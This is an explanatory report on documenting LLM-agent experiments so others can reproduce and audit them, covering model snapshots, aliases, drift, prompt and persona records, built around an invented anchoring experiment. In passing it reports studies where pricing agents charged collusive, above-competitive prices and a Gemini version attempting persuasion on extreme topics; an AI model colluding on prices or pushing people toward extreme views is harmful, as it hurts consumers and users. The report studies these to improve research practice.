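# Documenting experiments with AI agents so that others can audit and reproduce them

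## Experiments with LLM agents, and what it means to reproduce or audit one

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program, trained on a very large body of writing, that continues text. It produces its output one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. The pick usually involves chance, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. The text that a person or a program gives the model is called the prompt.

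Researchers usually reach the best-known models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their program send a prompt to the provider's computers and get the answer back. The provider keeps the model and can change or withdraw it. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with suitable hardware can then store a copy of this "open-weight" model and run it for as long as they like.

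An LLM agent is a model that software runs in a loop, so that it can take several steps, use tools or interact with others. *Sapien* (2026) describes tools as functions that gather information, such as reading an email, or change something in the world, such as making a bank transfer. At each step, the surrounding software, called the scaffold or sometimes the harness, gives the model the task and the history so far. The model then either requests another tool call or ends the task.

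*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used a plain version of this loop. Its scaffold let the model issue commands in Python, a programming language, and Bash, a language for operating a computer by text. The model wrote a command, the scaffold executed it and returned the relevant output, and this repeated until the model judged its answer ready or the system reached a usage limit. A run is one such process from start to finish, and the run log is the stored record of its inputs, outputs and tool calls. The scaffold varied even within this one evaluation, because two of the models, o1-preview and o1, seemed to struggle with tools and were given a slightly different one.

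That variation matters because an agent may not behave as its model's answers suggest. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) disputes that what a model says it would do in some situation predicts what an agent built on it will do. Agents differ from bare models in their inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing, and the prediction is safe only if behaviour stays the same across all four. The authors call their evidence preliminary and the question open. Even so, a paper that names only the model leaves out part of what its authors tested.

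### Behavioural studies and benchmark evaluations

In a behavioural study, researchers use agents in place of the people a psychologist or economist would study. The agents answer surveys, play economic games, face moral dilemmas or negotiate. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) traces the method to the hope that models could act as cheap proxies for human participants. A set of model-generated answers meant to stand in for human ones is called a silicon sample. Vaccaro adds that agents' behaviour is now worth studying for its own sake, because they negotiate and make purchases on behalf of people and companies.

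One real case comes from hiring. As Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, recount, Bano and colleagues examined the profiles of job candidates that models generate for recruitment in software engineering. They found a bias towards men, lighter skin and slim physiques, particularly for senior roles. No answer key exists for such a profile. The finding is a pattern across many outputs, and it depends on what the researchers asked for and how they coded what came back. (Some studies of this kind need no tools and hardly any loop, just a prompt and an answer. They leave less to document, but the problems are the same.)

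A benchmark evaluation scores agents on a fixed set of tasks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. The tasks ranged from fixing bugs in real software projects to handling airline customers' requests, and the main results were accuracy and cost.

Researchers have more freedom in a behavioural study than in a benchmark. A benchmark comes with its tasks and scoring rule, though whoever runs it still chooses the model, the scaffold and the settings. In a behavioural study, the researcher writes the prompt, invents the scenario and decides what counts as the outcome, and trying another version takes seconds and costs cents. Vaccaro argues that this combination of low cost and high flexibility distinguishes agent experiments from studies of people, which are flexible but expensive,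 and from benchmarks, which are cheap but more constrained.

### An invented pricing experiment

Later sections return to the following invented experiment. Researchers want to know whether agents show anchoring, the tendency of people to let a number they have just seen pull their estimate towards it. Each agent sets a price for the same item after seeing a suggested figure, which is 1,000 in some runs and 200 in the others. The median price is 620 after the high figure and 380 after the low one.

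The anchoring index expresses the effect as a single number. It divides the difference between the medians by the difference between the suggested figures:

anchoring index = (620 − 380) / (1,000 − 200) = 240 / 800 = 0.30

An index of 0 means the figure made no difference to the median price. An index of 1 means the medians are as far apart as the figures, and a negative index means the agents who saw the high figure set lower prices than those who saw the low one. Vaccaro takes the measure from Jacowitz and Kahneman and gives 0.3 to 0.6 as the typical range for people.

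The invented result is therefore at the bottom of the human range, and a paper could report that agents anchor much as people do. If the median after the high figure had been 600 instead of 620, the index would have been 0.275 and the claim would have been harder to defend. A slightly different prompt or a different rule for discarding odd answers could plausibly shift a median by that much.

### Reproducing, replicating, varying and auditing

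The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose results other teams have confirmed. Its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) defines a result as reproduced when a different team obtains it, with stated precision, using the same procedure and measuring system under the same operating conditions. In a computational study, the second team uses the author's own "artifacts" (code, data and other materials). A result is replicated when the second team obtains it using "artifacts which they develop completely independently".

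A second team reproduces the pricing experiment if it takes the original prompts, scaffold and analysis script, reruns the agents on the same model snapshot (one fixed, dated version of a model), and gets an index close to 0.30. In a replication, the second team would read the paper, write its own pricing scenario and software, and check whether its index is also close to 0.30.

ACM's phrase "with stated precision" matters here because an LLM agent will rarely set exactly the same prices twice. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, treat each run of a labelling task as one draw from a distribution, and they count a repetition as successful if it recovers the same distribution of results. On that view, reporting an index of 0.30 without a range is incomplete, because nobody can tell whether a second team's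 0.275 reproduces it. If the original team had repeated its whole experiment many times and found that the index mostly fell between 0.26 and 0.34, then 0.275 would count as a reproduction. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also warn that a stable measure is not necessarily accurate, because it can give the same wrong result every time.

A result is robust if it holds under reasonable changes to the design or the analysis. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) defines robustness as asking the same question of the same data with "justifiable alternative analyses". Experiments with agents need a broader definition, because researchers choose the model and the prompt as well as the statistics. A robust anchoring effect would still appear if they reworded the pricing task, switched to a comparable model or used means instead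 of medians.

An experiment is auditable if an outsider can check, from the record alone, what the researchers did and whether the reported result follows from it. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera call a similar property transparency. Without access to the model, an auditor of the pricing experiment could use the run logs to confirm that each agent saw the figure the dataset lists for it, look for logged runs that are missing from the analysis, and recompute the two medians.

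Audits and reproductions are easy to confuse, because in much of social science "reproducing" a study means running the same analysis on the same data file, and nobody expects a second team to bring back the original participants. With agents, a second team can recompute the index from the stored answers, which is part of an audit, or run the agents again, which is a reproduction in ACM's sense because it repeats the measurement.

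Authors disagree on what "reproducibility" and "replicability" mean, and some fields use them the opposite way round from others. ACM swapped its definitions of the two terms in 2020, so a badge it issued before then carries the older meaning.

| Source | Repeat with the original materials | Repeat with independent materials or new data | Vary reasonable choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM, since 2020 | Reproduced | Replicated | No term in the badge definitions |
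| ACM, before the change | Replicated | Reproduced | No term in the badge definitions |
| Center for Open Science | Reproducibility (same data, same analysis) | Replicability (independent data) | Robustness (same data, other analyses) |
| Timoneda and Vallejo Vera | Replicability (same data, code and model) | Reproducibility (same model, new data) | Robustness (same data, other models, versions or prompts) |

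Studies of commercial models can be hard to classify under even the clearest of these definitions. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat published software engineering studies, with little success, and found that their own work fitted neither of ACM's categories. They used the original materials, so it was not a replication. But some of the packages were incomplete and the models might have changed, so the conditions were not the same, as a reproduction requires. They used the two terms interchangeably, which is understandable but hides information that would help a reader tell whether a repetition failed because the finding was weak or because the model had changed.

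### How the four properties come apart

A study can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, a finding can be reproducible but fragile. When Vaccaro measured anchoring under 2,430 different specifications, the index ranged from below zero to above 1. Suppose a team published only one of those specifications, with an index of 0.45, and shared all its code. Another group could run the code and get 0.45 again, but that would not be enough to conclude that models anchor like people, because the result comes from one of 2,430 combinations of choices. Vaccaro likewise argues that open code is not a sufficient safeguard, because sharing the final pipeline lets others repeat it but doesn't show them the alternatives the researchers abandoned.

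The same gap appears in research on people. *Same Data, Divergent Results* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a research blog post, summarises a project in which more than 450 researchers reanalysed the original data of 100 social and behavioural science papers, each choosing their own method. About 74% of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion, but only 34% came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect size. Effect sizes agreed more closely in the checks in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* (2026), where the median effect was 99% of the published one and 72% of statistically significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction. Both sets of results come from existing data, whereas an experiment with agents also involves choices about how to produce the data.

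An agent's benchmark score can also be repeatable but wrong. Kapoor and colleagues tested an agent from the official repository of TAU-bench, a customer service benchmark. The agent's prompt included worked examples, and some of these were actual tasks from the benchmark, so the agent had seen part of the test. Anyone who reran the same code would probably have got a similarly inflated score, which would have seemed to confirm the original. The team found the leak only after it had finished evaluating the agent, when it audited the run logs with an automated analysis, and it then dropped the agent from its results.

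In the opposite case, outsiders can check a study but can't rerun it. Once a provider retires a model version, no one outside the company can repeat the runs that used it. If this happened to the model in the pricing experiment and the researchers had kept only a table of medians, readers would have to take the 0.30 on trust. With every prompt and answer, an outsider could still verify the index, apply a different rule for odd answers and see whether the agents understood the task. Kapoor and colleagues published the logs of all their runs, some 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, which people will still be able to inspect after the nine models are retired. But readers can't tell from logs whether new runs would give the same result, or what happened in trials that the researchers never saved.

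### What a reader would need to know to rerun the pricing experiment

As described above, the invented experiment has a question, two conditions and a result, which is about as much as an abstract usually gives. To rerun it, or to judge how far the 0.30 depends on decisions that its authors made along the way, a reader would also need to know:

- which model the agents used, in which exact version, on which dates, and whether through an API or from a stored copy
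- the full text of every instruction, including any persona (a description of a person or role for the agent to adopt) and the sentence that introduced the suggested figure
- the sampling settings, which govern how the software picks each token, and the limit on the length of an answer
- how many runs there were for each figure
- the scaffold, with its tools, its stopping rule and whatever the agents could remember from earlier runs
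- whether the agents worked alone or could see one another's prices
- what the item was, and whether the researchers tried other items
- how the software extracted a price from each answer, and what it did with refusals, price ranges and failed calls
- which answers the researchers excluded as outliers, why they compared medians, and what statistical test they applied
- which prompts, models and settings they tried before they settled on these, and what those trials showed

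## Which model ran: versions, dates and access

A name such as "GPT-4" doesn't identify exactly which model the agents used. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, where the company announces model withdrawals, lists five dated snapshots that a paper could call GPT-4, and such snapshots can behave very differently. Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions and found that GPT-4's accuracy on questions about prime numbers had fallen from 84% to 51%. Two teams testing "GPT-4" that year could therefore have reported contradictory results that were both correct.

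### What identifies a model

A report identifies a model adequately if a second team could use the report to obtain the same model or establish that it is no longer available to anyone. For a company-hosted model, the report needs to give the provider, model name, snapshot, dates of access, access route and any fine-tuning (further training on examples that the researchers chose). For a downloaded model, it also needs to give the quantization, the inference engine and a hash of the weights. If the second team gets a different result, each of these details lets them rule out a different explanation.

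| What to record | Example | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Provider and model name | OpenAI, GPT-5.4 | Another model family, or a smaller model with a similar name |
| Snapshot | `gpt-5.4-2026-03-05` | An earlier or later version under the same name |
| First and last date of access | 3 to 9 June 2026 | Changes that the provider made to the surrounding system at other times |
| Access route | Direct API calls | Instructions, filters and tools that a website, coding program or reseller adds |
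| Fine-tuning | None, or the data and procedure | Extra training that the second team doesn't know about |
| Hash of the weights | `d5b5e1b84868` | Altered or replaced weights |
| Quantization | 8-bit | Differences that come from rounding the weights |
| Inference engine | vLLM 0.11.0 | Differences in how the software carries out the calculation |

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and any change to the file produces a different string. Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model needs less memory, which also changes some of its answers. The inference engine is the program that loads the weights and computes each next token. Baltes and colleagues give the example of a Llama 3.3 model run with a program called Ollama. If researchers report the model's exact tag and checksum, anyone with suitable hardware can start the same model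 with one command. The model's name would not be enough. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) points out that Ollama and Hugging Face, two common sources of downloadable models, let people call a model either by a fixed version or by an alias that can later refer to a different version.

An alias is a general name that the provider can point to a new snapshot, and it can look exactly like a snapshot's name. On Anthropic's API, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias, but `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a fixed snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its model names with the 4.6 generation (*Model IDs and versioning*). Researchers therefore have to look up which kind of name they used, and providers don't always make this easy. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) audited nine providers and found that only two publish a central list of the snapshots their aliases currently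 point to.

### Aliases, chat products and routers

A paper that names only "GPT-4" doesn't identify which version ran. An access date narrows the possibilities but may not identify the version either, because a provider often offers several snapshots at once.

An alias is more informative with a date, provided that someone has recorded when the alias switched models. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists new snapshots behind the name `chat-latest` on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June and 6 August 2026. If the pricing experiment had used this alias from 20 to 30 June, its agents would have run on two different models. If the researchers had also finished all the high-figure runs before starting the low-figure ones, nobody could separate the effect of the figure from the effect of the new model. The model behind `deepseek-chat` also changed repeatedly, and Abraham and Bucknall traced it through ten documented releases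 in nineteen months.

An API reply usually includes the name of the model that produced it, and researchers can easily save that name with every call. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026), every reply to a request for `gpt-4.1` gave the model name as `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14`, a specific snapshot. Researchers still have to trust the provider to report the name accurately. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that lets outsiders verify that the model behind an API is the one described in its published evaluations.

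Chat websites are harder to document. The company usually places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's first message, and the user doesn't see it. OpenAI changed the one for GPT-5.2 Instant on 22 January 2026 to make the model more conversational, so a study that ran before and after that date used two different system prompts under the same model name. None of the seven providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample that run both an API and a chatbot discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses. Researchers can record the product, the model name in its menu, the dates and the account settings. They should also report whether the product could remember earlier conversations, which *GUIDE-LLM*, a reporting checklist for behavioural and social science by Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (2026), asks for. These details identify a product on certain dates rather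 than a model snapshot, so the paper's claims should be about that product.

The same problem can arise with a pinned snapshot if researchers reach it through a program built for another purpose. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, intercepted what command-line coding programs send to the model. By default, Anthropic's program wrapped each question in a 17,766-character system prompt about software engineering and added descriptions of 30 tools. Even its most minimal settings added some text. Two studies of moral dilemmas could therefore name the same snapshot but give it very different input if one used this program and the other used the API.

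Some services route each request to a model chosen by software. The model may change from call to call, so a single model name can't describe the experiment. Abraham and Bucknall report that no provider in their sample discloses the route in its API replies. This is a particular danger when comparing conditions. If a router sent longer or harder prompts to a stronger model, the two groups could run on different models without the researchers knowing. Researchers who can't switch routing off can only draw conclusions about the service as a whole.

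Resellers and hosting companies add uncertainty about which model ran. *EPC* (2026) reports that a measure of GPT-4o's preferences as an evaluator reversed between May and June 2026. The study reached the model through two third-party gateways and had not repeated the measurement on OpenAI's own API, so the gateways may have caused the reversal. Open-weight models have the same problem when someone else runs them. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI serves OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at a stated 4-bit precision, while Groq serves the same weights at a precision it doesn't disclose.

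### Whether a pinned model stays the same

The prime-number result compared two different models, so it is a reason to name the snapshot but can't show whether a single snapshot stays stable. The same is true of the more recent *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), which tested three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The May 2025 version attempted to persuade people on extreme topics at a very high rate, while the June version did so much less often.

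In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5 through the API in early October 2025 and compared the results with those that SpiralBench, the benchmark they used, had published in mid-August. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. Different teams took the two sets of measurements, so a difference in method could explain the reversal, but GPT-4o's results stayed roughly the same in the same comparison, which makes that less likely. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, notes that the study used an API name that the provider can redirect to updated versions. The reversal may therefore be a difference between versions.

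Pinning a model version may not keep its behavior constant. A user on OpenAI's developer forum, in the thread *Model comparison pages*, quotes the company's documentation as offering snapshots "so that performance and behavior remain consistent", and says this is untrue. Anthropic promises only that the weights behind a model ID never change. It says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change, occasionally producing "minor differences in observable behavior". OpenAI made such a change in March 2026, when it fixed a bug in how GPT-5.4 processed images without changing the model's name.

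At least three studies from 2026 have tested pinned models by asking them the same questions again:

- **An OpenAI snapshot, after three to four months.** *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?* (2026) gave `gpt-5.4-2026-03-05` the same 164 programming tasks in April–May and in August. The outcome was the same on 160 of them, and the average score went from 0.93 to 0.92. The authors found no strong evidence of drift.
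- **A Qwen snapshot, after days.** Zhu and Zhang sent 100 identical ranking requests to a dated snapshot several times a day. Repeats on the same day gave the same ranking 80.5% of the time, and repeats on different days 80.0%. A second round, spread over twelve days in August, gave 81.5% and 81.0%.
- **An Anthropic snapshot, after seven weeks.** Huang put moral dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August. With reasoning switched off, the influence of the order in which the options appeared roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091. The influence of asking "do you oppose?" instead of "do you approve?" stayed at exactly −0.273.

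Huang also found a larger change when requesting a low level of reasoning. The model reasoned before answering in 59% of the June trials but in none of the August ones. It had also begun to refuse to answer two dilemmas about veterinary medicine. Huang found no notice from Anthropic about any of these changes and could not identify the cause. The halving is an imprecise estimate because it is based on 11 matched groups of questions, although two larger comparisons found drops of 41% to 48%. Huang also ran the trials through a command-line program. The text it added stayed the same except for version numbers and dates, which the model could see.

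These results are compatible because a model can keep solving the same programming tasks while one of its biases shifts. Huang's data show that even two closely related biases don't always move together. The programming study also doesn't rule out a small decline, since its 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of four percentage points to a gain of one. OpenAI's claim has passed one direct test, on one kind of task. For a behavioural experiment like the pricing one, it would be unwise to assume that a pinned model name guarantees the same behaviour two months later.

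Zhu and Zhang's figures also show why drift is hard to measure. Identical requests to their Qwen snapshot produced different rankings about a fifth of the time even within a day, so a difference between June and August means little until researchers know how much two June batches differ. Kaplan reviewed several studies of drift in deployed models and found that none reported the smallest change it could have detected. Researchers can address both problems by running a fixed subset of trials twice on the first day and once more on the last. The difference between the two first-day batches measures the noise, and a larger difference between the first and last days suggests drift. Huang recommends a similar check before merging data from different dates.

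System fingerprints can't replace this check. A fingerprint is a code that some providers attach to each reply to identify the configuration that produced it. Zhu and Zhang saw 19 different OpenAI fingerprints in one day's requests, and pairs of replies with the same fingerprint agreed slightly less often (85.4%) than pairs with different ones (88.4%). DeepSeek's fingerprint never changed, but only 87.9% of its repeated rankings matched. Fingerprints are worth saving because a new one can reveal a change of configuration, but an unchanged fingerprint doesn't show that the model behaved consistently.

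### When the provider withdraws the model

OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months' notice for specialised variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. The company scheduled `gpt-4-0613` and `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` for shutdown on 23 October 2026, and the original GPT-5 snapshot, `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, for 11 December 2026. The GPT-5 snapshot will have been available for about sixteen months. Writing and peer review can easily take that long, so the model might be shut down before readers can try to reproduce a paper's experiments.

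After the shutdown, outsiders can't rerun the experiment on the original model, however complete the record is. They can only audit the saved logs. OpenAI recommends `gpt-5.6-sol` as the replacement for all three of these snapshots, but rerunning the pricing experiment on it would test whether anchoring also occurs in a different model, not whether the original 0.30 was reproducible.

Access is a bigger problem with fine-tuned models, because a team trying to reproduce the work also loses the means of rebuilding them. OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from existing ones on 6 January 2027. Even if researchers published all the data they used to fine-tune an OpenAI model, most readers can no longer repeat the procedure.

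Researchers can sometimes still run a model after its developer shuts it down. OpenAI says that some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity. Another host may also keep the model for longer. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September. A rerun through another host would change the access route, and the paper would have to report that change.

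Anthropic has also committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It could therefore make retired models available again, but the commitment doesn't give researchers access to them now. If Anthropic does bring back old models, researchers will need to know the exact snapshot a paper used to rerun its experiments on the same model.

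### Requiring an open-weight baseline

Baltes and colleagues recommend that researchers also run their experiment on an open-weight model, as a baseline. Others can check their copy of that model against its hash, so at least part of the study stays reproducible after the hosted model is withdrawn.

The baseline also helps to explain a failed reproduction. Suppose the pricing team had found an index of 0.30 on a commercial model and 0.22 on an open one. Two years later, a second team gets 0.10 and 0.22. Since the open model gave the same result, the prompts, scaffold and analysis script probably work as described. Most likely, the commercial model or the system around it has changed. Without the baseline, the second team couldn't distinguish such a change from a mistake in its own set-up.

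Zhu and Zhang ran an open model on their own server, using software designed to give the same output regardless of what else the server is doing. Repeated rankings agreed 98.7% of the time when the server was otherwise idle, compared with 74% to 88% on four commercial services. Agreement on their own server fell to 89% when they added other traffic. Zhu and Zhang propose that papers report one of three levels of model identity: a model name only, a snapshot that the provider has pinned, or self-hosted weights with a recorded hash, hardware and software. They add that researchers have to verify stability even at the highest level, because the settings alone don't guarantee it.

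The main objection to an open-model baseline is that the closed model may be the thing under study. Kirgis and colleagues wanted to know how ChatGPT responds to people who may be developing delusions, and no result from a Llama model could answer that. This is a good reason not to make researchers replace the closed model, but a baseline runs alongside it. The stronger practical objection is that the most capable open models are costly to run because they need substantial hardware. A prompt that works well on one model may also work badly on another, so a poor baseline result might reflect only an unsuitable prompt.

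Whether a paper needs a baseline should therefore depend on its claim. If a paper claims that LLM agents in general show anchoring, or only uses a model to label text, it doesn't need a particular company's product, and its authors should have to explain why they didn't include a model that others can keep. *GUIDE-LLM* is more lenient and makes justifying the choice of model optional for every study. A baseline is less valuable in an audit of one named product, and the money may be better spent on repeating some of the trials while the product still exists.

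## What the agent was told: prompts and personas

Two teams can use the same model snapshot and still run different experiments if they give it different prompts. The prompt serves the same purpose as the questionnaire and instructions in a study of people.

### What a complete prompt record contains

With a complete record, a second team could send the model the same text in the same order. The record needs to include:

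- the system message, or a statement that there was none
- every user message, word for word, with its line breaks and punctuation
- any few-shot examples, which are sample questions and answers that researchers put in the prompt to show the model what they want
- any template, along with the values that filled its blanks in each run
- the order of these parts, and which message each one was in
- any text that the software retrieved and added, such as search results
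- the history of how the researchers arrived at the wording

It is easy to report too little about a prompt built from a template. Baltes and colleagues reproduce a template that Lubos and colleagues used when they had a model judge software requirements. It has blanks for the quality to check, its definition, the project and the requirement. A reader who had only the template wouldn't know how the researchers had defined the quality, because the definition was filled into one of the blanks.

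In an agent experiment, the prompt can change at every step. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, made two pricing agents compete for 300 periods. In each period, an agent's prompt contained its goal, the product's cost, a price ceiling, the prices and sales from up to 100 past periods, and notes the agent had written for itself in the previous period. The main experiment therefore used about 25,000 prompts (42 runs × 2 agents × 300 periods). When the researchers replaced an agent's notes with a single sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent set substantially higher prices. Such notes are preserved only if every prompt is saved.

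Fish and colleagues also recorded where they put each part of the prompt. The description of the goal was in the user message in the main experiment, but in the system message when they repeated part of the work on GPT-5.2 two years later. A reader who compares the two sets of prices therefore knows that the position of the goal description changed along with the model.

For retrieved text, Vaccaro asks researchers to specify the retrieval mechanism, the collection of documents, and any filtering or ranking. Saving the retrieved passages as well is safer, since a web page may change before someone retrieves it again.

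Researchers may have chosen a prompt's final wording because it gave the result they expected, so the prompt's development history matters. Vaccaro gives the example of a researcher who tries fifteen prompts before settling on one. Readers need to know about this, even though it isn't misconduct, and Vaccaro would have researchers disclose it when they preregister the study. *GUIDE-LLM* has researchers report how much they refined their prompts, and whether they planned the changes in advance or made them after seeing interim outputs. A short log is enough if it gives each version's date and text, the reason for the change, and the results the researchers had seen by then.

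### Why a paraphrase is not enough

Suppose the paper on the invented pricing experiment describes its prompt in one sentence: "Agents saw a figure of 1,000 or 200 and then set a price." At least two prompts fit that description. In the first, the agent reads that a dealer has suggested 1,000, and in the second, that a random number generator has produced 1,000. A dealer's suggestion is evidence of what the item is worth, so an agent that moves towards it may be behaving sensibly, whereas any pull towards an irrelevant random number is a bias. An index of 0.30 would therefore be much stronger support for the claim that agents anchor as people do if the experiment used the second prompt.

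A paraphrase can also leave out a sentence that changed the result. If every agent copied the figure it was given, the medians would be 1,000 and 200 and the index would be 1. Researchers who saw this in a pilot might add "Use your own judgement" to the prompt and then get 0.30. A second team working from the paraphrase would probably omit that sentence, get an index near 1 and conclude that the original result was wrong.

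Fish and colleagues measured how much a few phrases in a prompt can change the prices that AI agents set. Both versions of their prompt made long-run profit the agent's top priority and encouraged it to explore different strategies. The first version warned against actions "which undermine profitability". The second allowed risky or aggressive options and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". The team ran each version 21 times on GPT-4. Agents with either prompt charged more than the theoretical competitive price, but those with the first charged substantially more, sometimes more than a monopolist would. "We told the agents to maximise long-run profit" would accurately summarise both prompts but omit the difference between them.

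The prompts' effects were hard to predict from their meaning. The sentence about lower prices gave the agents no new information. When the researchers asked whether undercutting a competitor increases sales, agents with either prompt said yes in all 20 trials. In a third version of the prompt, the researchers told the agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which in theory should make them compete harder. The average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685 (the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92), but the agents' notes became 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars.

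GPT-5.2 was run with only the first prompt. It charged 1.79 on average, so a newer model also prices well above the competitive level, but these runs don't test whether the prompt's wording still makes a difference. Outsiders may not be able to repeat the original comparison of the two prompts, because it used a GPT-4 snapshot that OpenAI scheduled for shutdown. The paper gives both prompts in full, so they can run the comparison on a current model.

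### How much wording and format change results

The early measurements came from benchmarks. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) recounts that Sclar and colleagues varied only features that should make no difference, such as capital letters, spacing and separators, and reported the spread in scores. Mizrahi and colleagues reworded the instructions in a study with 20 models, 39 tasks and over 6.5 million test instances, and found that this changed both the models' scores and their ranking. Another team found a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat.

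In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), changing only the separator between few-shot examples could shift accuracy by 30 points, but few papers would mention the separator when describing a prompt.

Most of this work used small open-weight models. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether larger models have the same problem, using GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models. It altered benchmark questions without changing the correct answers. For each kind of change, the table gives the largest drop in accuracy that any single change caused, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

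| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona or emotional phrase | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Stray characters affect the larger models less, but typos still hurt all of them. Researchers should therefore publish prompts with any typos intact, because correcting a spelling mistake changes the prompt. Paraphrases did little harm to most models, but GPT-4o wrote them, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that a model's rewording may make questions easier by standardising the language. Paraphrases written by people could do more harm.

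Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the prompt. They score each answer as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and split the variance of these scores into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question across prompts

The brittleness score is the share of the total variance in a model's scores that comes from within questions, between versions of the prompt. For example, a model might answer two questions, each under four versions of the prompt, and get the first right every time and the second right twice. The total variance is 0.1875. The average scores are 1 and 0.5, so the variance between questions is 0.0625. The variance within questions is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second, which averages 0.125. The brittleness score is therefore 0.125 / 0.1875, or about 67%. In the real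 data, it was roughly half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones.

These figures probably overstate the effect of wording. Each model answered each version only once, so random variation between runs counts as sensitivity to the prompt, as the researchers acknowledge. Choosing the largest drop from several noisy measurements exaggerates the effect further. A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, but some of those changes may also have been due to chance.

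The scoring software may also cause some of the sensitivity. Many benchmarks use a fixed rule to extract the answer, such as looking for a letter after the word "Answer". If a new prompt leads the model to write out the correct option instead, the rule marks it wrong. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compared such rules with a second model that judged whether each answer was correct. With the judge, the average correlation between the open models' rankings under different prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on one science benchmark. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that the judge has its own prompt, so researchers also need to measure how much its verdicts depend on wording.

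Scoring rules can't easily explain the changes in Fish and colleagues' prices. Their software extracted a number from each answer and retried if the format was wrong, which was the case for only 0.3% of GPT-4's answers in a related single-seller experiment. The prompts changed the agents' decisions. A behavioural study may be more exposed to wording than a benchmark, because a pricing question has no correct answer that a model could find regardless of phrasing. Both kinds of evidence support publishing the exact prompt text and saving the raw answers so that others can apply a different scoring rule.

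### What a persona record has to keep apart

A persona can describe the agent's own role or the person it serves. Imagine that the pricing researchers gave an agent this one: "You are a 61-year-old woman from Ohio. You run a second-hand furniture shop and dislike haggling." A complete record separates three things:

- the text that the model received, including any instruction about how to use the persona
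- the population that the persona is meant to represent, if any
- the method that produced it

A persona's text alone doesn't reveal whom it represents or where it came from. A persona describing an American woman over 60 who owns a shop could represent American shop owners, Americans over 60 or nobody in particular. She could be a real survey respondent, or the researchers or another model could have made her up. If she is a survey respondent, the researchers can compare the agent's answers with hers. If they invented her, the experiment shows only how the model responds to that description.

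*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) distinguishes the population being simulated, the method of creating personas, and the text given to the model. To simulate the population of Moldova, the paper samples Moldovan respondents from the World Values Survey and converts their answers into personas. The text includes a general instruction before the persona description, and the paper tests separately how much that instruction matters.

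Instructions on how to play a persona are easy to overlook because they don't describe the person. The prompt template in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) includes the instruction to answer "strictly from this persona's point of view". A less strict instruction could produce different answers from the same persona description. The paper also documents a version of the prompt with no persona, so readers can compare the two.

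### Five formats for one persona

*Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 papers and sorted their personas into five formats. A shop owner persona looks quite different in each format.

| Format | The shop owner in this format |
|---|---|
| "I am" | "I am a 61-year-old woman from Ohio. I run a second-hand furniture shop." |
| "You are" | "You are a 61-year-old woman from Ohio. You run a second-hand furniture shop." |
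| Preferences | "I love restoring old furniture. I hate haggling." |
| Real conversations | Her earlier chat messages, in which she asks how to price a walnut dresser and complains about a customer |
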